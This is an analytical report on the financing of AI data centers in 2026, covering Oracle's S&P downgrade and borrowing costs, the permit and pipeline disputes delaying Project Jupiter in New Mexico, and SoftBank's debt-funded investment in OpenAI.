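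How much Oracle has raised since then is unclear, because by December 5 it had not published its accounts for September to November. In mid-November, *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) put Oracle's debt at $135 billion, about $10 billion more than at the end of August. The difference could be new borrowing or a broader definition of debt.

Oracle is also asking its customers to provide more of the money. It signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts in the first quarter and said it would not have to raise extra capital for them. Some customers will pay in advance and others will supply their own chips. This reduces how much Oracle must borrow for new business, but most of its backlog predates these contracts.

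### The July downgrade

On July 9, 2026, S&P lowered Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk. It also cut Oracle's short-term debt rating from A-2 to A-3, according to PPC Land, and gave both ratings a stable outlook, meaning it did not expect to change them soon.

S&P's reasoning was partly about Oracle's shift toward cloud infrastructure, the renting out of computing power. That business provided 27% of revenue in fiscal 2026, and S&P expected it to provide almost 60% by fiscal 2028. Customers who rent chips can switch suppliers more easily than those who have built their operations around a database. BondbloX, a bond-trading platform, reported that S&P also cited fast-changing competition and an uncertain path to profitability.

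Rising costs were the more immediate problem. S&P had expected capex of $60 billion in fiscal 2027 before Oracle told it to expect up to $95 billion. BondbloX attributed the increase to more expensive components and new contracts. S&P had also underestimated Oracle's spending for fiscal 2026. In 2025, when it changed Oracle's outlook from stable to negative, it forecast capex of nearly $27 billion and free cash flow of about $1 billion for that year. Oracle's capex was more than twice the forecast, and it ended the year with a cash shortfall of $23.7 billion.

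S&P's other main concern was OpenAI, which it called a "key credit risk." It estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of the $638 billion backlog, or roughly $320 billion. Dubitsky put the share at about 45% of the September backlog of $664 billion, or $299 billion. If OpenAI paid late or not at all, Oracle would still owe money for the buildings and equipment it had ordered. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use some of their spare capacity for their own services, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*, but Oracle has far less work of its own to fill any spare capacity.

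Ranganathan described S&P as the first to move, so the other two large rating agencies had not lowered Oracle's rating before July 9. In July 2025, Moody's had kept Oracle at Baa2, its equivalent of BBB, but changed the outlook to negative, according to *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025). Moody's expected large negative free cash flow and growing debts, much as S&P did a year later. Scott (2026) reported in *Credit Markets Brand Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) And SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCX) As Junk* that Oracle still had investment-grade ratings on November 28.

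Oracle's shares rose 2.7% on the day S&P downgraded the company, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). Investors may have been relieved that S&P had stopped short of a junk rating, or they may have expected the cut. The shares fell nearly 6% a week later and stood at around $125 on July 22, almost 30% lower than a month before.

### What a fall to junk would do

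A fallen angel is a company whose credit rating drops from investment grade to junk. Oracle would be an unusually large one, and Dubitsky thinks it could be the largest in history. *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's main index of US corporate bonds, more than any other non-financial company except Amazon. Funds that track the index would have to sell the bonds if Oracle left it.

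A single downgrade would not necessarily force funds to sell. Bloomberg uses the middle rating when all three large agencies rate a company, so a cut to junk by S&P would remove Oracle from the index only if Moody's or Fitch also rated it junk. A cut by S&P alone could still cause some selling, because some funds have stricter rules and others would sell in anticipation of a second downgrade.

Oracle's 5.95% bond due in September 2055 yields about 8.0% at a price of 77 cents on the dollar. If the remaining buyers wanted another half a percentage point of yield, the price would fall to about 73 cents. The bond's holders would bear that loss, while Oracle's payments would stay the same.

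Oracle would pay more interest on new borrowing. An extra percentage point on the $24 billion to $36 billion it may need this year would cost $240 million to $360 million annually, less than 2% of its pre-tax profit in fiscal 2026. Nearly all the bonds it sold that year have fixed coupons, so the interest on most of its existing debt would not rise quickly, though Oracle warns in its annual report that a downgrade could raise the interest on some of it. Oracle could afford these costs, but it would be in much more trouble if lenders refused to lend.

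Oracle also warns in its annual report that a downgrade could change the terms of long-term commitments such as data center leases, or make some of them unavailable. A downgrade could also disqualify Oracle from contracts with certain customers and require it to provide more collateral or letters of credit, which are bank guarantees of payment. Oracle does not include immediate repayment of its bonds in this list of consequences.

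Collateral could matter more than interest. If landlords and suppliers with $100 billion of contracts demanded security for 5% of the value, Oracle would have to tie up $5 billion in cash or bank credit just when both had become harder to get. How much its contracts require is not public. Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data center operators, which is some evidence that it takes such rules seriously. Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service noted that the suit came only weeks before the downgrade.

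Short-term borrowing has probably already become harder for Oracle. Its commercial paper program lets it borrow up to $10 billion in unsecured debt that it repays within months, and it had $1.5 billion outstanding in May. Few investors buy commercial paper rated A-3, so Oracle may not be able to count on the full $10 billion.

### Bond and CDS prices from July to December

Oracle's borrowing costs had been rising for months before the downgrade. In September 2025 it sold 30-year bonds with a coupon of 5.95%, and in February 2026 it had to offer 6.70%. The coupon on its 40-year bonds rose by the same amount, from 6.10% to 6.85%.

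Stanciuc reported that by mid-July the yield on Oracle's ten-year bonds was closer to junk-bond yields than to those of other investment-grade companies. In September the price of five-year credit default swaps on Oracle passed 200 basis points, a level it had last reached in the 2008 financial crisis.

Oracle's 2055 bonds traded at 77 cents on the dollar in late September, after the company warned the developer of its New Mexico data center that it might delay lease payments. Peck reported that credit default swaps on Oracle rose on September 24 as news of the warning spread. The bond price is consistent with the 8% yields that some commentators mention. Oracle would therefore have paid about two percentage points more a year on a new 30-year bond than it had twelve months earlier, partly because Treasury yields had also risen.

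The evidence for a 9% yield is weaker. Mark (2026) gave that figure in an October 20 investment blog post, *Oracle debt yields near 9 percent as shares slide*, without naming the bond or the source of its price. The 5.95% bond due in 2055 would yield 9% only if its price fell to about 69 cents on the dollar, 8 cents below its September price. That is possible in a month when CoreWeave's bonds collapsed and Oracle's shares lost 8.8% in a day, but the 8% figure is much more reliable.

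CDS prices are a better guide than bond prices to what happened next, because changes in Treasury yields affect them much less. Dubitsky put the price at around 300 basis points on November 12, roughly 50% higher than in mid-September. That implies a five-year default risk of roughly 12% to 23%, depending on how much of the price covers expected losses. Scott found that credit traders were still treating Oracle as a junk borrower on November 28.

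Hedging by banks explains part of this, and they probably bought more CDS as their loans to Oracle's landlords looked riskier. But hedging does not explain why Oracle's bonds also did badly. Investors were almost certainly more worried about Oracle itself in November than in July. They were still far less worried about Oracle than about CoreWeave, whose spread had reached about 1,000 basis points.

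### The dispute over the rating

In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Purdue University accounting professor Koharki (2026) argued that S&P should already have rated Oracle as junk. Koharki pointed out that S&P expects Oracle's revenue to rise 239% between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2028 while its debt rises 412%. S&P also expects free cash flow to be negative every year from 2025 to 2027.

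S&P largely accepts his description of Oracle's current finances. On a call with investors on July 13, its analysts said that Oracle's current figures were not those of an investment-grade company. They described Oracle and SpaceX, the rocket company that also builds AI data centers, as "both no doubt outliers for investment-grade." S&P kept Oracle above junk because it expected Oracle's AI contracts to produce a lot of cash in their third, fourth and fifth years. It also gave weight to Oracle's wish to stay investment grade and its willingness to sell shares. Oracle then sold $19.9 billion of shares and slightly reduced its debt, which lends some support to S&P's judgment.

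Rating a company on its future makes sense when most of the costs come first, because an agency looking only at the current year would mark down good projects along with bad ones. But this depends on forecasts, and S&P admits that it cannot see far ahead. It called Oracle a "show me" story and said that it was always "playing catch up" with the company's capex plans. In both of its large errors so far, for fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027, S&P underestimated spending. This record is Koharki's best evidence. Dubitsky adds that S&P has acknowledged loosening the conditions under which it would downgrade Oracle.

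Another of Koharki's arguments is less convincing. S&P expects Oracle's interest costs to rise 271% by 2028, much less than its debt, which he says could happen only if its interest rates fell substantially. But interest often lags behind debt when a company is borrowing quickly. In fiscal 2026 Oracle's debt rose 40% and its interest expense 29%, even though its new bonds carried higher coupons than before. It sold $25 billion of them in February, so it had paid only about four months' interest on them by the end of the fiscal year. Companies also add some interest to the recorded cost of unfinished buildings, which keeps it out of interest expense for a while. S&P's forecast may be too low, but interest growing more slowly than debt doesn't prove it.

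S&P has said it might cut the rating again if Oracle's ratio of debt to EBITDA rises above its current level or if free cash flow is not positive in fiscal 2028. The second condition looks very hard to meet. If capex stayed at $90 billion that year, operating cash flow would have to exceed $90 billion, more than twice the $39.5 billion Oracle would generate in fiscal 2027, excluding prepayments, at the first quarter's growth rate. Oracle also expects capex to rise. It could narrow the gap by collecting more prepayments, having customers bring their own chips or postponing projects, but without one of these it will probably miss the target.

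Oracle says customers have already agreed to pay. Maxson expects about half of the backlog, or $332 billion, to become revenue within 36 months. That would average $111 billion a year, compared with total revenue of $67.4 billion in fiscal 2026. She also said that once a project is running at scale, nearly all of its after-tax EBITDA becomes free cash flow. As evidence of strong demand, Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said its AI chips were in use 97.9% of the time. He also said customers agreed to pay 20% more than the old prices for chips whose contracts ended during the quarter, although most of those chips were at least four years old.

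The renewals matter because a chip that still earns good money after four years is more likely to pay for itself before it wears out or becomes obsolete. But they are limited evidence, because Oracle bought those chips before the boom, when it was buying far fewer, and their prices rose during a shortage. The chips Oracle is buying now will come up for renewal around 2030, when customers may have many more to choose from.

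Oracle's quarterly accounts allow a rough check on whether the investment pays. Cloud and software revenue rose $4.25 billion from a year earlier, while the direct costs of providing those services rose $2.79 billion. About $1.8 billion of the extra cost was probably depreciation, which uses no cash. New business was therefore bringing in roughly $3.3 billion of cash a quarter, or $13 billion a year, before interest and tax. At that rate, Oracle would take a little over four years to recover the $55.7 billion it spent on capex in fiscal 2026. With interest at 6%, it would take nearly six years, about as long as companies expect chips to last.

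This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since some of the $55.7 billion paid for buildings that will outlast the chips and for data centers that had not yet opened. Even so, it suggests that Oracle's profit margin on AI is so thin that a long delay or a renewal at a lower price could turn a good project into a poor one. The estimate also assumes that every customer pays, and nearly half of the backlog depends on OpenAI.

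Dubitsky goes much further than Koharki, arguing that Oracle deserves a rating of B or CCC, around six steps lower. He puts its debt at 9.3 times earnings by including obligations, such as leases, that are not yet on its balance sheet. Oracle owes this money, and leaving it out makes the company look safer than it is. But his ratio compares payments for future data centers with the earnings of those already open. It therefore reflects the worst case, in which the new ones earn nothing, rather than the likely outcome.

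Another view is that the problem is mostly specific to Oracle. Quirke wrote that Oracle was the only large AI spender that seemed to have run out of room to borrow, and the ratings support this. S&P rates Microsoft AAA, Alphabet AA+ and Amazon AA, all at least seven steps above Oracle. These companies could borrow much more before their finances resembled Oracle's.

The other large hyperscalers have the same cash shortfall as Oracle. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 across the six companies it counts as the largest hyperscalers: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Oracle's free cash flow is negative because, like the others, it is building data centers years before they pay for themselves. Its weak rating comes mainly from the debt it had before the boom and its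 dependence on one customer.

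## Project Jupiter and other data centers held up by permits

Oracle can turn its backlog into revenue only if the data centers it has agreed to rent open on time and have electricity. One of the largest, Project Jupiter in southern New Mexico, had no permit for its power plant and no gas supply in September 2026. That month, Oracle warned the developer that it might delay lease payments. About 20 banks had already agreed to lend $18 billion for the project.

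### The parties and their money

Project Jupiter is a campus of four large buildings near Santa Teresa, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, close to Texas and Mexico. It belongs to Stargate, a data center program led by OpenAI and SoftBank that President Trump announced in January 2025. The campus would need 2.45 gigawatts of power, according to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026).

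| Party | Role |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Would use the computing power and pay Oracle for it |
| Oracle | Tenant, responsible for securing electricity |
| Stack Infrastructure | Developer of the data center |
| Blue Owl Capital | Investment firm that owns Stack and has about $3 billion of equity in the project |
| About 20 banks | Lenders of about $18 billion |
| Yucca Growth Infrastructure | Applicant for the power plant's air permit |
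| Bloom Energy | Supplier of the plant's fuel cells |
| Energy Transfer | Owner of Transwestern, which would build the gas pipeline |

The loans and Blue Owl's equity total $21 billion. Based on Cleary Gottlieb's figures, the shell of a 2.45-gigawatt data center would cost $20 billion to $34 billion, so this money could pay for the buildings but not the chips inside them. Local reports value the whole campus at $165 billion, more than twice what Cleary Gottlieb's figures imply even with chips and servers included. The $165 billion may include replacing the chips several times.

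If the $21 billion is all the money raised so far, the banks supplied about 86% of it, more than the usual 60% to 80%. Oracle's lease probably made them willing to lend more, which leaves them heavily dependent on Oracle's ability to pay.

### The gas pipeline and the state's land

A campus this large could wait years for a grid connection, so the developers planned to generate electricity on site, originally with two gas-fired power plants. KANW's *Data center Project Jupiter's greenhouse gas emissions could rival NM's largest cities* (2025) reported that the plants could emit more than 14 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, more than the state's two largest cities combined. The proposal drew more than 7,000 public comments. The state agreed to hold a hearing and postponed its decision from April 22 to July 21, according to States Newsroom.

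In April 2026, before the state had ruled on the original design, the developers applied to use fuel cells instead of gas turbines and diesel generators. Public comment on the change opened in June (Oracle, 2026). A fuel cell makes electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. This greatly reduces the pollutants that cause smog, but the carbon in the gas still becomes carbon dioxide. The new application put greenhouse gas emissions at about 8.8 million tons a year.

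Fuel cells on this scale would need about 400 million cubic feet of gas a day. Transwestern proposed to deliver it through the Green Chile Project, a new pipeline about 17 miles long. The pipeline would cost roughly $60 million, a third of one percent of what the banks agreed to lend, but the campus cannot run as designed without it.

Most of the pipeline's route crosses federal land. The federal government authorized those 16 miles after a 14-day review under emergency procedures, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline*. But 0.63 miles of the route cross state trust land, which New Mexico leases out to raise money for schools, hospitals and other public institutions. The state's commissioner of public lands, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission on March 20, as KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application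 for gas pipeline* (2026) reported.

Energy Transfer asked Land Commissioner Garcia Richard to reconsider her refusal of the pipeline, and on July 14 she refused again. She cited Project Jupiter's greenhouse gas emissions and its strain on the state's water, and said the pipeline offered very little benefit to the institutions the land supports (New Mexico State Land Office, *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request*, 2026). She wrote that the burden on natural resources and the surrounding community was "extreme" (Bowling, *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline*, 2026). Energy Transfer replied only that it was still working through the permitting requirements.

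A short buried pipe would do very little of this damage itself. Garcia Richard objected mainly to the campus it would supply, so the dispute is partly about whether an official who controls a small piece of a project should judge all of it. Her position has some support because the state would bear the pollution and water use while the lease brought in little money. However, other state agencies examine air pollution and water in detail, and they might approve the project.

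New Mexico's Justice Department objected that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) did not properly consider the data center when it assessed the pipeline's environmental effects, according to Heatmap's *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026).

FERC's approval could eventually allow the pipeline to cross state land despite Garcia Richard's refusal. In *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that a pipeline company with a federal certificate can use eminent domain to take the state land it needs if it pays compensation. But using that power would probably mean another lawsuit and more delay.

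Oracle had asked FERC in May to act in time for gas to flow by August 15, and warned that its costs would otherwise rise substantially. In August the expected opening moved to February 1, 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), a company blog that draws on federal filings and Bloomberg's reporting. The advocacy group New Energy Economy then asked the state to throw out the air permit application, arguing that nobody could know whether the project would exist until it had a lawful gas supply, Searchlight New Mexico reported.

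### The dispute over the air permit

The developers cannot build the fuel cell plant until the New Mexico Environment Department approves its emissions. In July the department scheduled a public hearing for October, according to KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026). The developers' lawyers asked for an earlier date, and the hearing officer moved the hearing to September 14.

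Opponents said this left them too little time to prepare. New Energy Economy complained to the state Supreme Court that the hearing officer had rushed the case and refused its requests for discovery, in which each side obtains the other's evidence. It called this a "trial by ambush," according to Searchlight New Mexico. The developers replied that a pause would only harm New Mexicans by delaying the project's economic benefits.

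On August 23 the court halted the hearing and, in a separate order, told the state engineer to pause an emergency permit for a well that supplied the construction site, according to Rep. Stansbury's office (2026). On September 1 it refused to let the air permit case partly resume (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico's top court denies Project Jupiter request*). On September 17 it unanimously rejected the challenge and let the case continue (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). The court gave no reasons, so it's unclear what it thought of the complaint about fairness. By mid-October the hearing officer had stepped aside and the case had no hearing date.

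The delay gave the state's staff more time to check the developers' figures. New modeling doubled the estimated concentrations of some pollutants from the plant, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). The department's emails became public on October 14, and the next day Oracle announced that it and Yucca Growth Infrastructure would accept an enforceable limit on the plant's output. The limit would cut permitted greenhouse gas emissions from 8.8 million to 5.7 million tons a year and those of other pollutants by about 35%, according to Oracle's announcement on WebWire, *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*.

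Oracle said the campus could still run as many computers as before, so the earlier application may have assumed that the plant would run much harder than necessary. Oracle described the cut as the normal result of the state's technical questions and public comment, which is fair. But the cut also supports the opponents' case against hurrying, because if the hearing had gone ahead on September 14, the state might have considered a permit for emissions that the developers now say they don't need.

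Water use is also a worry in this dry agricultural region. Michigan Public (2026) cited an earlier newspaper report that the project would need a million gallons a day. Oracle told Bowling that the new cooling and fuel cell systems would use less water in a year than nine American households. At a typical 300 gallons per household per day, nine households use about a million gallons a year, which is what the earlier report said the project would need each day.

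Both figures could be right, because Oracle's estimate came after the switch to fuel cells and excludes construction. New Mexico's state engineer, Elizabeth Anderson, told Michigan Public that the project was using an existing water right and would not take water from farmers. Still, residents have good reason to be wary of numbers that change so much. In *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan* (Robin, 2026), Oracle's head of infrastructure planning acknowledged that people were asking why they should believe a company whose story had changed, and called the question fair.

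Oracle's main argument is economic. It promised 4,000 construction jobs, 1,500 continuing jobs and $50 million for the county's water system. Oracle's *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026) also listed $360 million in payments to the county. *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses* (Lopez, 2026) reports that by October Oracle said it had awarded more than $994 million in contracts in the state. These benefits are substantial for a rural county, although most of the jobs would end with construction. But they do little to answer Garcia Richard's objection, since her office has to consider what the state's land earns.

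### Loans at 90 cents on the dollar

The banks that financed Project Jupiter wanted to sell much of the debt to other investors but struggled to find buyers. In September the loans were worth about 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. On the full $18 billion, that is a paper loss of $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion. Split equally among 20 banks, the loss would be $80 million to $100 million each.

The loss is only on paper because no borrower has missed a payment. A bank that keeps its share until the loan matures will lose nothing if the developers repay in full. American banks generally don't have to mark down a loan they mean to keep just because its market price has fallen, but they must mark down one they are trying to sell. The discount therefore gives a bank a reason to keep debt it had planned to sell.

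A buyer who pays 90 cents on the dollar for a floating-rate loan with a 7% interest rate and four years left earns about 10.2% a year, or 3.2 percentage points more than the loan's rate. With five years left, the buyer would earn about 2.6 points more than the loan's rate.

Even the smaller figure is higher than the price of credit default swaps on Oracle in September, about 200 basis points, so investors who bought the loans were probably charging for risks besides Oracle's credit. They could have worried that the campus would open late, that the loans would be hard to resell, or that banks had too many similar loans to sell. The price alone cannot show how much each worry mattered.

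When news of Oracle's warning broke on September 24, spreads widened sharply on bonds for other AI data centers with Oracle as the future tenant, Peck reported. The spreads narrowed somewhat by the end of the day, so investors seem to have decided the warning was less alarming than it first looked.

### What the force majeure notice does

Oracle's warning to Blue Owl's developer was a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events outside a company's control may delay or excuse its duties under a contract. Oracle cited possible delays in securing power. Bloomberg reported the notice first, and Reuters' *Oracle triggers 'force majeure' on data centre project over power delays* (2026) then described the lease based on one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

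By that account, Oracle cannot end the lease under any circumstances. It pays a lower rent during development and is responsible for the cost of the debt. Blue Owl earns 9% a year on its equity during this stage. Once the campus is complete, Oracle pays a higher rent and Blue Owl's return should rise to about 11%.

Oracle is also responsible for securing the site's power. Without some protection, it might have to start paying the higher rent in 2028 for buildings it could not power. The notice extends the period of lower rent. Blue Owl would still receive the higher rent for as many years as planned, but starting later.

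How much this saves Oracle depends on what the higher rent covers. Raising Blue Owl's return from 9% to 11% adds only $60 million a year on $3 billion of equity. The saving would be much larger if the higher rent also repays the loans. For example, repaying $18 billion over 15 years at 7% takes about $1.98 billion a year, compared with $1.26 billion for interest alone. In that case, the notice would let Oracle postpone paying roughly another $720 million for each year of delay.

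Oracle's claim could also face a legal objection, because force majeure covers only events outside a company's control. Oracle doesn't control New Mexico's land commissioner, but it helped choose a power plant that needs a new pipeline. Whether a refused permit counts would depend on the wording of the lease. Blue Owl gave no public sign of wanting to contest the claim.

Both companies played down the notice. Oracle said that it was fully committed to New Mexico and that Project Jupiter "remains on our planned schedule." Blue Owl said the notice did not change the financial commitments to the project. These statements don't contradict Reuters' account, since a company can protect itself against a delay it still hopes to avoid. But analysts at RBC Capital Markets, whom Peck quoted, took the notice as a sign that Oracle now thought the risk serious enough to need legal protection.

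Shareholders had more reason to worry than Blue Owl did. Oracle's shares fell around 4% that day. According to Wheatley, KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader told Barron's that investors feared Oracle would have to wait longer to turn its backlog into revenue. Ader added that such problems could spread to other companies, but would hurt Oracle more because it has less cash to spare.

Peck thought the notice might give bondholders some comfort, because it suggested that hyperscalers can delay payments for data centers that aren't ready. If Reuters' source is right, that comfort is small, because Oracle can postpone part of the rent but can't get out of the lease or avoid the cost of the debt.

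### Whether the campus can open in 2028

By October the buildings were going up, but construction of the power plant had not started (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). The state had until November 23 to decide on the air permit. On October 30, *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (Searchlight New Mexico, 2026) reported that neither the Environment Department nor the hearing officer would rule on whether to keep to that deadline.

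On November 5, Gentin (2026) reported in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* that the state and the developers had jointly asked to postpone the hearing. The developers had spent the summer trying to bring it forward, and this was the first time they had wanted the permit to take longer, even though the finished buildings still had no power. They had changed the plant's design only three weeks earlier, so the state probably needed time to study the new design.

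Oracle's schedule looks very tight. According to Nexithon Technologies, the permit application lists November 2029 as the fuel cell plant's completion date, with construction starting once the permit is issued. If that date holds, the campus could open in 2028 only partially or with electricity from another source.

Bloomberg reported on October 8 that Oracle was considering bringing in gas by truck, at about four times the cost of pipeline gas. If gas use falls in line with emissions under the October limit, the campus would need about 260 million cubic feet a day. At an assumed half a million cubic feet per truck, a truck would have to arrive roughly every three minutes, day and night. Assuming pipeline gas costs $3 per million British thermal units, trucked gas would cost about $850 million more a year. Trucks could supply the first part of the campus, but they would be a poor substitute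 for a pipeline once the whole campus is running. They also don't solve the permit problem, since Oracle would still need somewhere it is allowed to use the gas.

Oracle has told county commissioners that it would have to buy electricity from the grid if the state refused the air permit. The commission's chair warned that the county had written its bond agreements for the project assuming on-site power, so it would have to approve them again. A grid connection for more than a gigawatt would also be hard to get by 2028.

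### What a year's delay costs

At an assumed rate of 7%, a year's interest on $18 billion is $1.26 billion. It would be close to that by the planned opening, when the developers should have drawn most of the loans. Oracle bears most of the cost under the lease as Reuters' source described it.

| Cost of a one-year delay | Billions of dollars | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on the loans at 7% | 1.26 | Oracle |
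| 9% return on Blue Owl's $3 billion | 0.27 | Oracle |
| Rise in Blue Owl's return from 9% to 11% | 0.06 | Blue Owl, which receives it a year later |

Oracle would pay about $1.53 billion for a year in which the campus brought in no revenue. This would be an extra year of payments, because the years of higher rent would still follow in full. The sum equals about 9% of Oracle's fiscal 2026 profit, so Oracle could afford it, but it would add to the billions Oracle must already raise from investors.

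A lawyer for the developers gave a much higher figure, $325 million a month from November, according to KANW (2026). That is $3.9 billion a year, about two and a half times the payments in the table. It could include idle contractors, more expensive fuel and lost revenue. The lawyer was arguing for an earlier hearing and had reason to choose a high estimate, so the figure is probably an upper limit.

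But $3.9 billion could be too low if Oracle has already bought the chips. At the prices Cleary Gottlieb gives, chips and servers for 2.45 gigawatts would cost about $32 billion to $42 billion. If they lose their value evenly over six years, they would lose $5 billion to $7 billion of it during a year in storage. Oracle can avoid most of this loss by ordering the chips later or sending them to another data center, and it has a strong incentive to do so.

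The banks keep collecting interest as long as Oracle pays. Their risk is that the loans, which they agreed to in late 2025, come due before the campus is finished. A construction loan of three to five years would mature between late 2028 and late 2030. If the power plant is not complete until late 2029, the developers may have to ask for an extension or refinance a campus that is still short of electricity. Blue Owl would take losses before the banks did, but its $3 billion of equity is small relative to the $18 billion of debt.

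### Delays elsewhere and the November votes

Project Jupiter is unusual because it has trouble with its land, fuel, air permit and water at the same time. Many data centers have only one of these problems, and the developer can often pay to get around it. Oracle has run a data center outside Salt Lake City on trucked gas for more than a year, and it uses trucked gas at a campus under construction for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, according to Nexithon Technologies. At both sites, Oracle pays more for fuel to avoid waiting for a pipeline.

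A delay costs much less if it comes before construction. The company behind Project Tango, a proposed data center in Palm Beach County, Florida, asked to postpone its zoning hearing from April 23 to July 15, 2026, according to WUSF's *Hearing over Palm Beach County's contentious data center has been delayed* (2026). A developer at that stage has paid for land, lawyers and plans, but does not owe interest on billions of dollars of construction loans. At Project Jupiter, banks made loans and builders started work before the state had approved a power source for the buildings.

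These examples cannot show what share of American data centers are late. A reliable count would have to separate projects that opponents stopped from those that developers would have dropped anyway, and decide whether a postponed hearing counts as a delay. The local votes of November 3 show that opposition reaches well beyond New Mexico. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures to restrict data center construction in 10 states, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents there and elsewhere cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

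CNBC counted ballot measures, not canceled projects. One measure might affect several data centers, or none if nobody planned to build in that town. The results also overstate national opposition to data centers, because residents are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where many people already oppose a project. Even so, losing almost all of these votes across 10 states is a bad sign for developers who still need local approval.

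New York adopted a one-year ban on large data centers, and New Mexico's lawmakers were considering a moratorium, according to Nexithon Technologies. Congress was considering a bill to speed up permits, and Heatmap asked whether it would have helped Project Jupiter. The bill probably would have made little difference, because the federal land review took only 14 days and the longest delays came from a state land office and a state air permit. A faster federal decision on the pipeline would help, but the campus would still need the air permit.

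The local votes against new data centers may help banks that have lent against finished ones. If new data centers become harder to build, those that already have permits and power become scarcer, and their owners can charge more. Banks with loans on unfinished data centers may have to wait longer to be repaid.

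## SoftBank: borrowing to invest in OpenAI

SoftBank, which leads Stargate with OpenAI, borrows mainly to invest in shares of other companies. A cloud company, by contrast, borrows to build data centers and hopes to repay its lenders from what customers pay to use them. Many of SoftBank's shares produce little cash, and its OpenAI shares produce none because OpenAI spends more than it earns. To repay a large debt, SoftBank usually has to sell shares or borrow again, and both get harder when share prices fall.

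SoftBank also controls a Japanese mobile phone company. SoftBank's phone division earned ¥668 billion ($4.2 billion) before tax from April to September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026), a news report based on SoftBank's accounts. But other investors own part of the phone company, so SoftBank receives only its share of the dividends. In the same six months, SoftBank's own investment business had finance costs of ¥669 billion, about the same as the phone division's pre-tax profit.

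### The stake in OpenAI

On February 27, 2026, SoftBank promised to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $730 billion before the investment. It paid in three installments of $10 billion, on April 1, July 1 and October 1, through Vision Fund 2, one of its technology funds. The last payment brought its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%.

At the end of September, before its last payment in October, SoftBank had invested $54.6 billion and valued its OpenAI shares at $99.6 billion, a paper gain of $45 billion. Adding the October payment at cost brings the stake to about $110 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth around $840 billion.

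That valuation is an estimate, because OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange. SoftBank recorded no change in the valuation between March and September, while the prices of its listed holdings moved every day. A high valuation can help SoftBank borrow, but it doesn't provide the cash to pay interest.

SoftBank is also developing a power plant and data center campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease, as 서 (2026) reported in *'닥공 경영' 손정의, AI 베팅 액셀만 밟다 5조 손실*. If OpenAI ran short of money, SoftBank could lose both rent from the campus and much of the value of its OpenAI shares.

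### From a bridge loan to 9.75% bonds

In SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*, chief financial officer Yoshimitsu Goto said the company pays for new investments with bridge loans, which are short-term loans from banks, and then looks for longer-term money to replace them. He explained that the best time to raise money from an asset is rarely when a new investment has to be paid for.

In March 2026, SoftBank arranged a bridge loan of up to $40 billion, due in March 2027. It used the loan for its April and July payments to OpenAI, and borrowed the July money on the day it paid, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). It drew $30 billion in total, repaid the last $25.9 billion on September 15, six months early, and canceled the unused $10 billion at the end of the month.

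| Source of money, April–September 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Bank term loan, September | 11.9 |
| New loan backed by OpenAI shares, August | 10.0 |
| Increase in a loan backed by Arm shares | 5.0 |
| Contracts to hand over Intel shares later | 7.4 |
| Dollar and euro bonds, September | 11.1 |
| Other bonds, including those sold to Japanese households | 14.6 |
| Total | 60.0 |

*Excludes the bridge loan. Yen amounts here and below use a rate of about ¥158 to the dollar, the rate at the end of September.*

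Arm, the largest of the listed companies SoftBank controls, designs chips. In a loan backed by shares, the lender can take the shares if the borrower does not repay. The lender can often also demand more collateral or early repayment if the share price falls far enough, so a market fall can leave the borrower needing cash immediately. The Arm share price that would trigger such a demand on SoftBank is not public.

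The Intel contracts are prepaid forwards covering SoftBank's whole stake in Intel. SoftBank received cash at once and agreed to deliver the shares or their value later. Intel's shares then rose, and SoftBank recorded a loss of ¥322 billion ($2.0 billion) on the contracts, though it gained more than three times as much on the shares. Intel's 28.6% fall on October 30 probably hurt SoftBank less than it would have without the contracts.

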